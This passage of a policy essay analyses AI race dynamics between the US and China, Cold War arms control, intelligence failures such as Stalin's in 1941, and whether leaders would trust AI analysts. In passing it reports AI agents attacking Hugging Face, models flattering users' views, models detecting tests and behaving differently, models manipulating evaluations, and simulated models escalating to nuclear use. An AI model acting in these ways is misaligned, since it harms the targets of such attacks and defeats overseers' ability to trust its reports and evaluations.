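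Fearon's argument also reduces the value of winning, because a victorious America could not safely impose its will on a nuclear-armed China either. If winning is worth 0.8 instead of 1 and a rival's victory is worth 0.6, with the pause still worth 0.7 and the chance of winning still 60 percent, racing is worth at most 0.72. Pausing is then better if the risk of catastrophe exceeds about 3 percent. Even stopping alone is better than racing if that risk exceeds about 17 percent, provided the rival, no longer under pressure, builds its system safely. Advocates of restraint need both parts of this argument: that losing is tolerable and that winning brings only a modest advantage.

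Nuclear weapons deter invasion better than they deter economic pressure or political interference. Fearon himself worries that AGI could help small groups build biological, chemical or radiological weapons and help hostile actors undermine trust within a society. A state could keep its deterrent and still suffer badly if its rival led in AI, and many countries have no nuclear weapons of their own. His argument is therefore a strong reply to the fear that a rival with a decisive advantage will conquer them, but a weaker reply to the fear of living with a much more powerful rival.

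In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability also depends on what leaders expect AI to do, even if they are wrong. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may attack first. Information could be very useful here, because the dispute is largely about engineering. For instance, joint studies of whether AI could find hidden submarines might calm both sides. But each side would have to avoid revealing how it hides its own submarines, and a finding that AI could locate them could frighten both.

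Rendall and colleagues accept that some fears of a first strike may be unjustified but think they could still make states quick to act in a crisis. They describe three kinds of danger from racing: a rival may overtake the country that started the race, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of superintelligence. A country losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI, as the Soviet "dead hand" system gives some precedent for doing. A cyberattack might also disable part of a country's forces without its knowledge, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win.

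The danger of war can make a leader prefer a pause even if they trust engineers to keep AI under control. In the original example with v at 0.5, a leader who sees a 5 percent chance of losing control prefers to race. If the leader also sees an independent 8 percent chance of an equally bad nuclear war, the combined risk is about 12.6 percent, just enough to make the pause better. Two governments may report different risks of catastrophe because one counts war and the other does not. A forecaster could correct for this by stating what each estimate covers.

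### What a frightening event can change

A leader who dismisses the risk today might change their mind after a serious accident. Events in 2026 partly support this. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei cited the attack, along with AI's growing ability to build its successors, as a reason to slow down. He had warned about AI for years, but said he had become convinced only in the previous few months that the risks required a slower pace.

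Two months after the same attack, Trump called the danger a hoax. This may be partly because people who start with different estimates can learn from an event in the same way and still reach different decisions. Suppose an attack like this is three times as likely in a world where racing would end in catastrophe as in one where it would not. A leader who first put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 10 percent should raise it to 25 percent, while one who began at 0.5 percent should raise it only to about 1.5 percent. With v at 0.5, the first leader switches from racing to favouring a pause, and the second keeps racing. For the second to favour a pause, the event would have to be about 28 times as likely in the more dangerous world. An event that clear might itself be a disaster, or come too late for a pause to help.

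Leaders can also change what they do without changing what they say they believe. Trump signed the accord with the companies two weeks after calling the danger a hoax. His administration had also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, ABC News reports, and he boasted of stopping the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He may object to the idea that AI could destroy humanity and still act on narrower threats, such as cyberattacks. Agreements on those threats would not require him to accept Amodei's estimate of the threat to humanity.

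A dramatic attack by AI agents shows both that the technology is hard to control and what such agents could do in a rival's hands. A leader who then fears both catastrophe and defeat more will want a reliable mutual pause more than before, but will be even less willing to stop alone.

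## Why leaders may not act on AI-generated assessments

An AI system might one day correctly conclude that China is two years further behind than US intelligence agencies think. This could slow a race only if the assessment reached the US president and the president trusted it, understood it, accepted the political consequences of acting on it, and acted in time. If each of these five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time when the earlier ones have, the government will act on about 33 percent of its correct assessments. Even if every correct assessment reached the president, the government would act on only about 41 percent of them.

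### Correct warnings that leaders dismissed

Governments have long failed to act on some assessments from human analysts. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) argues that major intelligence failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, and less from analysts missing relevant facts. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. Betts doubts that reorganising the agencies or appointing a devil's advocate would help much, because these remedies either take time that leaders don't have or create new problems. While working briefly as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts never had time to read all the analyses relevant to the job. An AI that produced more reports would add to the reading. One that summarised them would save time, but a leader who read only the summary would depend heavily on the AI's choice of what to leave out.

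*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis 1976) explains how biases, such as the tendency to fit new evidence to existing beliefs, distort leaders' reading of a rival. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) tested related ideas against more than 30,000 documents from three periods: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, continued to see the Soviet Union as expansionist even after its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, took costly steps to reassure the West. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, still believed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that Moscow was merely opportunistic.

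Two leaders who start with different estimates should at least revise them in the same direction when they see the same evidence. Weinberger and Vance hardly revised theirs. A hawk can explain away a concession as a trick or a response to economic trouble, and will explain away further concessions the same way.

Yarhi-Milo also found that leaders and intelligence agencies used different evidence to judge a rival's intentions. The agencies mostly counted weapons, while leaders relied more on the rival's actions and on their own impressions of its leaders, including their tone of voice and mood. Stansfield Turner, Carter's director of central intelligence, recalled that when he briefed the president, he had to remember that Carter had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Turner had not. In the two American cases, Yarhi-Milo found no sign that leaders used the formal intelligence estimates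 to judge Soviet intentions.

A president who had just spent two days with Xi Jinping might trust the meeting more than an AI's assessment of China based on chip shipments, electricity use and satellite pictures. That would not always be a mistake, because assessments based on physical evidence can be wrong. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff counted German forces and judged that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and war came in September 1939. But Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain did no better by relying on Hitler's personal assurances.

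### Stalin in June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. By one count, Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings beforehand (cited in Steury 2006, a CIA historian's review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*).

One of the last reports came from Berlin on 16 June and gave the correct date for the invasion. Stalin sent for Pavel Fitin, his head of foreign intelligence, the next day. In *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, a memoir written in 1970, Fitin recalls that Stalin asked what kind of man had supplied the report. Fitin answered that he was a German opponent of fascism who worked in the Air Ministry and was very well informed. Stalin called the report disinformation and told his visitors they could go. They telegraphed Berlin to check it, but the invasion began before they got an answer.

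Stalin was sure that Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union until Germany had dealt with Britain, and a German deception campaign encouraged this belief. The campaign included two letters, if they are genuine, in which Hitler told Stalin that German troops were moving east to escape British bombing. Stalin also suspected that other governments were trying to trick him into a war with Germany.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why so many warnings could have so little effect. Suppose Stalin put the chance of an attack at 5 percent and was certain he would receive a flood of warnings if one was coming. If he thought the chance of such a flood with no attack planned was only 10 percent, the warnings should have raised his estimate to about 34 percent. If he thought that chance was 80 percent because his enemies would invent warnings, his estimate should have risen only to about 6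 percent. An 88th warning would not have helped if he thought the same enemies could have invented it too.

Other steps besides trust also failed. Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views. Golikov prospered, while his predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, who had insisted on telling Stalin the truth, was shot in October 1941. Stalin also feared that military preparations would give Hitler an excuse to attack. According to Fitin, Stalin did not order troops on the border to prepare for combat until 21 June, the day before the invasion.

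The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. Kirill Anderson, interviewed in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, points out that the warnings gave different dates and that Soviet agencies sometimes contradicted one another. Steury adds that some German troop movements had other explanations, and that Stalin had no particular reason to trust Churchill or Roosevelt when they tried to warn him. Fitin also had an interest in showing that his service had been right. But Steury concludes that Soviet intelligence served Stalin well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring it.

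Hitler's intelligence services badly underestimated the Soviet army. In 1942 he told the Finnish commander, Marshal Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone crazy who said the Soviets had 35,000 tanks. But he added that if he had known, "I would have taken the decision to invade anyhow." That may have been bravado, but if he meant it, an accurate count would have worried him more without preventing the invasion.

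### How people respond to a machine's advice

A dictator cannot intimidate an AI into changing its assessment, but he can replace it with one whose assessments he prefers. It is less clear whether leaders would believe an AI more readily than they believe people. Researchers have found that people sometimes rely on automated systems more than the systems' reliability justifies (automation bias) and sometimes reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it deserves trust (algorithm aversion).

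In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person decided whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times with feedback and then judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received advice, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

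People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to do so.

| Measure of background in AI | Chance of switching at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

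Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. In their view, beginners are wary of AI, people with some background trust it too much, and experts know when to question it. The claim about experts is less certain because these figures combine switches towards right and wrong answers, so an expert who seldom switches may be sensibly cautious or may be ignoring good advice.

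The adviser's description had little effect. Calling the AI extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised the rate of switching by about 1.7 percentage points, and the effect for human analysts was almost the same. People followed the human more often when both advisers were described as extensively tested, but they followed the AI more often when both were described as still in testing. Preferring a machine's advice to a person's, as in the second case, is called algorithm appreciation. People who did better during practice also switched less, by about one percentage point for each aircraft they had identified correctly. If political leaders are unusually confident in their own judgment, they may be harder to persuade than the average participant.

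Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft. It is a poorer substitute for a president who has days to decide whether to stop a national AI programme and many advisers who want different things. Earlier research they cite found that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise, and that a visible failure damages trust even in a normally reliable system.

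There is little evidence from officials themselves about whether they would act on AI-generated assessments. War on the Rocks describes a survey experiment with members of the British Parliament and the public about computers that could launch nuclear weapons automatically. The researchers concluded that states might use such systems to coerce others, since automation could make an otherwise unbelievable threat believable. This suggests that politicians may take a machine's threats seriously, but it isn't evidence that they would follow its advice.

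### Whose machine it is

Leaders have reasons to distrust even an accurate AI analyst. The company or government that trains it will usually have views about the race. If Anthropic's model advised a pause, a leader who shared David Sacks's suspicions of the company could dismiss the advice as self-serving. American and Chinese leaders could also suspect each other's models of exaggerating the dangers of trying to stay ahead or catch up.

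The system may also produce assessments that its users want to hear. Companies train AI models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with their own views. Golikov slanted his reports because of what Stalin rewarded, and training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. A president's staff could check by asking the same question several times, hinting at a different preferred answer each time. If the conclusion changed with the hint, they would know not to rely on it.

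Tampering is harder to rule out, because a rival could alter the model, bribe someone who maintains it or plant false documents for it to read. The German deception of 1941 worked by supplying false evidence, and an honest AI that read Hitler's letters might have been fooled too. It could have checked them against thousands of other reports faster than any human staff, but a careful deceiver would have tried to falsify some of those as well.

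If Washington and Beijing agreed to use the same model, they could check that both were running identical copies. But each government would give its copy different secrets, so the copies could still reach different conclusions. China could also use its copy to practice deceiving the one in Washington. The jointly hired auditor that Forethought proposes would avoid the conflicting conclusions, but only if both governments let it see the relevant secrets.

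Each side could also build its own system and compare the results. Suppose the two systems answer a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, and each system is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they are right about 94 percent of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, they are still right only 80 percent of the time when they agree. Two models trained on much of the same public text would probably fall somewhere in between.

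### Advice that nobody can explain

A leader who trusts an AI in general may still want to know why it reached a particular conclusion. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the policy group ARI, contrasts modern AI with older automated weapons, whose engineers could trace why a given input produced a given output. Modern systems are trained rather than programmed step by step, and people cannot reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike those in their training, such as the approach of superintelligence.

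A simulation published in February 2026 gave leaders a specific reason for caution. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced a planned action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

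Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation randomly escalated moves that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

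The models' forecasts are more relevant to their use as analysts. They were fairly accurate in games without a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of those games but in every game with a deadline, and its opponents did not predict the change. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might conceal preparations for a nuclear strike but, like Stalin, dismissed the warning and predicted that GPT-5.2 would only threaten a strike.

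These results are weak evidence about how an AI would perform as an adviser, though a president who disliked its advice could easily cite them. Payne asked the models to play leaders, some of whom the instructions described as inclined to take risks, in a contest that one side would win. An analyst's job is different, and newer models have replaced the three he tested. Recent models also often detect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in a simulation may not match their behaviour in a real crisis. And if a model is biased towards escalation, its advice to hold back should carry more weight, because the bias cannot explain that advice.

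### The cost of acting, and the time it takes

Even a leader who believes a warning may be unwilling to accept the political consequences of acting on it. If a president pauses AI development because of a secret assessment and no disaster follows, critics can say there was never any danger. Betts cites the same difficulty with warnings of war, where a prediction of attack looks wrong if the attacker gives up because its target has prepared. A president who races and narrowly avoids disaster may never have to justify taking the risk.

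Leaders also find it politically hard to abandon a position they have defended in public. Chamberlain and his colleagues had used their impressions of Hitler to persuade the cabinet, staking their reputations on them. Hitler broke his promises by occupying the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, and this changed Chamberlain's mind more than any intelligence estimate had. An AI that explained its reasoning clearly could make changing position easier, because the president could use the explanation to persuade Congress. But if the best evidence came from spies, publishing it might expose them.

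Leaders who doubt an assessment also lose time having it checked. Suppose an AI detects a rival's forbidden training run early enough to give the president seven days to decide on a response. If human analysts take five days to check the finding, the president has two days left. Fitin's telegram to Berlin was a check of this kind. Governments could save time by deciding in advance which findings need human confirmation, but they would have to trust the system before the crisis.

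### Can a track record earn trust?

An AI could make thousands of forecasts a year, and officials could score every one, giving it a more detailed record than any human adviser has. Leaders who would ignore a certificate of reliability might trust a system that had been right for years about troop movements, export figures and test results. The small effect of calling an adviser "extensively tested" is only weak evidence against this, because Horowitz and Kahn's participants read a description but never saw the AI's past results.

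Accuracy on ordinary questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year, worried colleagues predicted war and he denied it, and he was "only wrong twice". At one forecast a year, he would have been right about 96 percent of the time but missed both world wars.

A false alarm can also damage the credibility of someone who is right the next time. Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. After May passed without one, the chief of staff, General David Elazar, found it hard to challenge the intelligence officers. He was right that Egypt and Syria would attack in October, but he failed to persuade his colleagues.

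Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because they depend on many factors and there are few historical examples. He observes that major wars usually happen in large part because clever leaders with reasonably good information decide badly, and he doubts that AI will change this. Leaders may come to trust forecasts about AI itself sooner, because a prediction that a rival's next model will pass a particular test can be checked within months. It may not be possible to check a prediction about what the rival's government would do with a decisive advantage until that government has one.

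### Leaders who trust AI too much

Over-reliance may be the more common mistake. Payne notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could support decisions in a crisis, and people who use a tool every day may stop questioning it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, calls automation bias the chief danger of military teams that combine people and machines. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, find examples in self-driving cars, airliners and air defence, and warn that even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Failures in the batteries' automated tracking and identification systems contributed to the accidents, as did the crews' usual practice of leaving the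 automatic settings on.

Most of this evidence concerns operators who have seconds or minutes to respond, while the cases of ignored intelligence concern leaders with days or months. Both errors could occur in the same government if junior staff accepted an AI's conclusions too readily and passed them to a president who rejected the unwelcome ones. Jervis's account suggests that leaders would be most likely to over-rely on an AI when it agreed with them.

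Acting on an AI's assessment would be dangerous if the AI was wrong. American leaders accepted a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, and a false AI report that a rival was close to superintelligence could start a race that better-informed leaders would have avoided. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, thinks automation bias may decline as people gain experience with AI. He also expects nuclear-armed states to use AI more dangerously when they are less confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. If so, the governments most afraid of losing a race would also be the most likely to let AI make urgent decisions.

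Stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. But the American government has less influence over those beliefs than companies and individuals who attract investment by predicting enormous changes. An accurate AI-generated forecast would have to compete with their predictions in both Washington and Beijing. Even if it convinced Washington that no decisive advantage was coming, China might still attack American data centres if its own leaders believed one was.

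## Does arms control follow better relations or cause them?

Leaders who trust their forecasts and their inspectors may still refuse to sign an arms agreement with a government they regard as an enemy. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals who badly need an agreement are usually too hostile to reach one, and that by the time they are friendly enough to sign, they hardly need it. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, had argued decades earlier that people acquire arms because they think they will have to fight, and that having arms is not why they fight. If so, a treaty that limits weapons does not resolve the dispute that led the rivals to arm.

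David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official (not the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who wrote about Eisenhower), applies this to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025). He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing world order, while Russia and China want to replace it and so do not want what Americans call stability. He cites Ronald Reagan's remark that "we're armed because we mistrust each other" and points out that the United States does not need arms control with Britain or France. He would keep talking to Moscow and Beijing, but expects the talks to expose more disagreements than they settle. He also doubts that greater transparency about weapons would make either government accept an order it wants to overturn.

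This version of the argument is hard to test because any outcome fits it. If friends sign a treaty, it was unnecessary. If enemies fail to sign one, that confirms the theory, and if they do sign, the treaty was a mistake that one of them will exploit. The argument also leaves out the many governments that are neither friends like Britain nor wartime enemies. Two governments can disagree completely about who should lead the world and still both want to avoid an accidental nuclear war, so they may still be able to agree about some weapons.

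### Four explanations and the order of events

Arms agreements and good relations often occur together, which could happen for several reasons.

| Explanation | What should come first | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Better relations produce agreements | The rivals ease their political disputes | They sign a treaty, and abandon it when relations worsen |
| Agreements improve relations | Hostile rivals sign a treaty | Disputes outside the treaty become easier to settle |
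| Something else produces both | A new leader, a budget problem or a frightening near miss | Relations and arms talks improve at about the same time, in either order |
| Each reinforces the other | A small step in either | Treaties and political settlements alternate and grow, and a setback in one harms the other |

The order of events is imperfect evidence, because governments may sign a treaty when they expect relations to improve later. A signature is also a poor measure of goodwill. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that states pursue in negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage. The United States and Britain sought advantage in the 1920s, when they used a naval treaty to hold Japan to six-tenths of their own strength. Trachtenberg complains that Moscow negotiated for advantage during the Cold War. But if Washington was doing the same, then rivals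 can reach a deal even when both seek advantage.

### The 1972 agreements

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that capped missile launchers. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, count the 1972 talks among those that succeeded during détente, a period of relaxed tension. Relations affected the timing. President Johnson had proposed talks in 1967, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed them by more than a year.

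The United States and the Soviet Union were still on opposite sides of the Vietnam War when they signed the 1972 arms agreements. Two weeks before the summit, Nixon ordered the mining of Haiphong harbour in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and Brezhnev received him in Moscow anyway. Both leaders had other reasons to want a deal. The Soviet Union had caught up in missiles and had fought border clashes with China in 1969, and Nixon had just visited Beijing. Missile defence was expensive and so unpopular in the US Senate that one version of the programme survived by a single vote. These pressures encouraged both an arms agreement and calmer relations, so one need not have caused the other.

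The agreements did not keep relations good. The superpowers backed opposite sides in the Middle East in 1973 and in Angola soon after, and Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Yet the limits outlasted détente, which they would not have done if treaties simply followed relations. Both countries kept observing the interim agreement after it expired in 1977, and the ABM Treaty lasted until the United States left it in 2002.

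Trachtenberg considers the ABM Treaty a failure for a different reason. American officials hoped that giving up missile defences would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build large offensive forces, but the largest Soviet buildup of missiles able to destroy protected targets came afterwards. He is right that they were mistaken. But the interim agreement limited launchers and not warheads, and the United States had already begun putting several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, so the two countries competed in warheads, which the agreement did not limit. AI developers might likewise compete in other ways if a treaty capped only the size of training runs.

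### The INF Treaty

Egel and Vaynman use the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as their main evidence that rivals can reach agreements when relations are bad. Talks began in November 1981, during one of the worst periods of the Cold War. Two years later the Soviet delegation walked out as American missiles arrived in West Germany. Negotiators returned in March 1985, the week Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and he and Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987.

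Relations had begun to improve by then, since the two leaders had held summits in Geneva and Reykjavik. But Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan and Germany was still divided. The largest political changes came after the treaty: the withdrawal from Afghanistan, deep cuts to Soviet forces in Europe and the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe. When a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan in 1988 about having called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he said he had been talking about another era.

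The treaty is a serious problem for Gray's thesis because it was neither unattainable nor trivial, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. It is weaker evidence that agreements improve relations. Gorbachev wanted to reduce the military burden on the Soviet economy and end the confrontation with the West, and he might have tried to end the confrontation even without the treaty. The treaty and better relations probably reinforced each other in these years. The treaty gave each leader something to show domestic critics, and it let inspectors into places that had been closed for decades.

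Known cheating did not prevent the INF Treaty either. Egel and Vaynman recount that the Soviet Union had broken the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and that the United States negotiated the INF Treaty while that dispute was unresolved. The Soviet Union did not deal with the violation until 1989.

The end of the INF Treaty fits Gray's argument better. The United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, and left the treaty in 2019. Both countries have since deployed missiles that the treaty would have prohibited. The treaty had therefore probably been limiting deployments, although by then both countries also had more reason to want such missiles.

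### New START

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, during an attempt to repair relations after Russia's war with Georgia. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Relations had improved before the treaty, as Gray would expect.

Relations then worsened for years, but the treaty survived. Inspectors kept visiting bases in both countries after Russia seized Crimea, and both countries met the treaty's limits by the 2018 deadline. In early 2021, with relations still poor, they extended the treaty for five years.

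Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after his full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He complained that Washington was asking to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them. This is an extreme case of the transparency–security trade-off, and it suggests that hostility can end arms control by making the same inspections more dangerous to accept.

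Russia said it would still respect the limit on warheads. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe it for a year after New START ended if the United States did too, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. By then the limits had lasted nearly six years after inspections stopped. A skeptic could reply that they survived because they required so little, since neither country was ready to expand its forces quickly.

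Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the three presidents announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade. If these include real limits on weapons, they will be strong evidence against Gray's argument. Hotlines and notifications would not be, because even hostile governments can agree to them.

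### Why a change of leader can help

Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* links deals between adversaries to domestic political volatility, such as a change of leader or ruling coalition. Rosato argues that states have reason to mistrust a rival because nobody can foresee who will lead it in the future. But a new leader also makes old assumptions about the rival less reliable. The rival may have become easier to deal with, so refusing to negotiate could waste an opportunity, and a monitored agreement limits the damage if the rival has not changed.

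The explanation that new leaders make arms control possible fits Gorbachev well. It also fits Obama and Medvedev, who had each been in office for less than two years when they signed the 2009 commitments that led to New START. It fits the 1972 agreements less well, because Nixon was fairly new but Brezhnev had led the Soviet Union since 1964. The Soviet Union also changed leaders three times between November 1982 and March 1985, and the INF talks collapsed under the first of the new leaders. A change of leader may create an opportunity for an agreement, but the leaders still have to want one.

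If political volatility creates openings for arms control, the next opening for an AI agreement is more likely to come from an American election or an eventual succession to Xi Jinping, who has led China since 2012, than from a better inspection system. A new leader who wanted a deal could still move faster if engineers had already worked out how to verify it.

### Whether treaties change behaviour

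Comparing rivals that sign treaties with those that do not can give a very misleading answer. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals. Relations are improving in 50 pairs, and 40 of those sign treaties. Relations are worsening in the other 50, and 10 of those sign. Suppose also that treaties have no effect, and that an arms buildup follows in 20 percent of the improving pairs and 80 percent of the worsening ones, whether or not they sign.

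| | Pairs | Later buildups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a treaty | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Did not sign | 50 | 34 | 68% |

In this example, the treaties appear to halve the risk of a buildup but actually have no effect. Researchers therefore have to compare states that signed with states that were about equally likely to sign but didn't. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to do this for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. This is encouraging evidence that treaties can do more than record what states already intended. But most members of that treaty were not in a close race with one particular rival, and there have been too few agreements between great powers to learn much about their effects from statistics.

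### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI safety. The first took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. Beijing calls the continuing talks an AI dialogue, while the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

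*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, meant to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation, and not as arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between the two countries, or provide for verification or enforcement.

Such measures can still be useful. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea, and they kept meeting to review incidents even when relations later worsened. Both navies knew what counted as a near-collision, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody has said publicly which incidents the AI channel covers, who will staff it or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Without shared criteria,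 one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

A government may also choose not to answer a hotline. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that the more Americans stress its importance, the more resolve Beijing can show by ignoring it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

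Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

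Bessent said competition would not affect this agreement, which is plausible because the agreement leaves both countries free to compete as before. He also said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described that month's round of the dialogue as scheduled. By early December there was no public report that it had taken place, though officials may have met without announcing it. Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong.

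So far these events fit several explanations. The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations, so better relations may have made them possible. They also followed the July attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings from company heads, so shared alarm may have led to them. Gray could also say that the two governments agreed only where neither had to give anything up.

### How a weak agreement could build trust

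Joining an incident channel reveals almost nothing about a government's intentions, since one determined to race would join too. Reporting accidents honestly through the channel might reveal more. Suppose China sees a 20 percent chance that the United States is a determined racer. It thinks an ordinary American government would report an embarrassing AI accident 60 percent of the time, while a determined racer would do so only 20 percent of the time, to avoid pressure to slow down. If the United States reports one accident, China's estimate should fall to about 8 percent. A second report would bring it below 3 percent. In the mistrust game, restraint was possible at up to 5 percent when being left behind was very harmful.

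This is the most plausible way for a confidence-building measure to improve relations, but it works only if a determined racer would report less. If China thought such a government would report accidents just to seem trustworthy, it would learn nothing from the reports. The rival could also treat each report as intelligence. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former officials recommend the AI talks partly because they could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can also read this recommendation, and may say less as a result.

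Weisiger thinks the harder problem is getting leaders to want serious negotiations. They have to believe that having no agreement could be disastrous, and Cold War leaders came to believe that only after the Cuban missile crisis. Even then, a government that seems eager for a treaty encourages its rival to ask for more on other issues. If Washington badly wanted an AI treaty, Beijing could ask for concessions on Taiwan or chips, and members of Congress would object that the treaty was not worth them. Better forecasts might convince leaders of the danger without a crisis, but a forecast that frightened only one government would weaken that government's bargaining position.

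### Agreements between governments that do not trust each other

Egel and Vaynman argue that arms control has never required trust that the other side will comply. Each state needs only to believe that the other sees some benefit in cooperating. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an AI agreement on this basis. Washington and Beijing would agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a general speed limit. These signs could include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, or increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards, both countries would pause specified kinds of development.

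Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and punished heavily enough, that compliance is the better choice. Suppose a secret advance is worth 50 to a state if nobody notices, and getting caught means a loss of 100. Cheating then has a negative expected value once the chance of detection is above one in three, whether or not the states trust each other. If the advance would bring a decisive advantage worth 1,000, however, the chance of detection has to exceed about 91 percent, and the rival must still be able to impose the penalty on a state with such an advantage.

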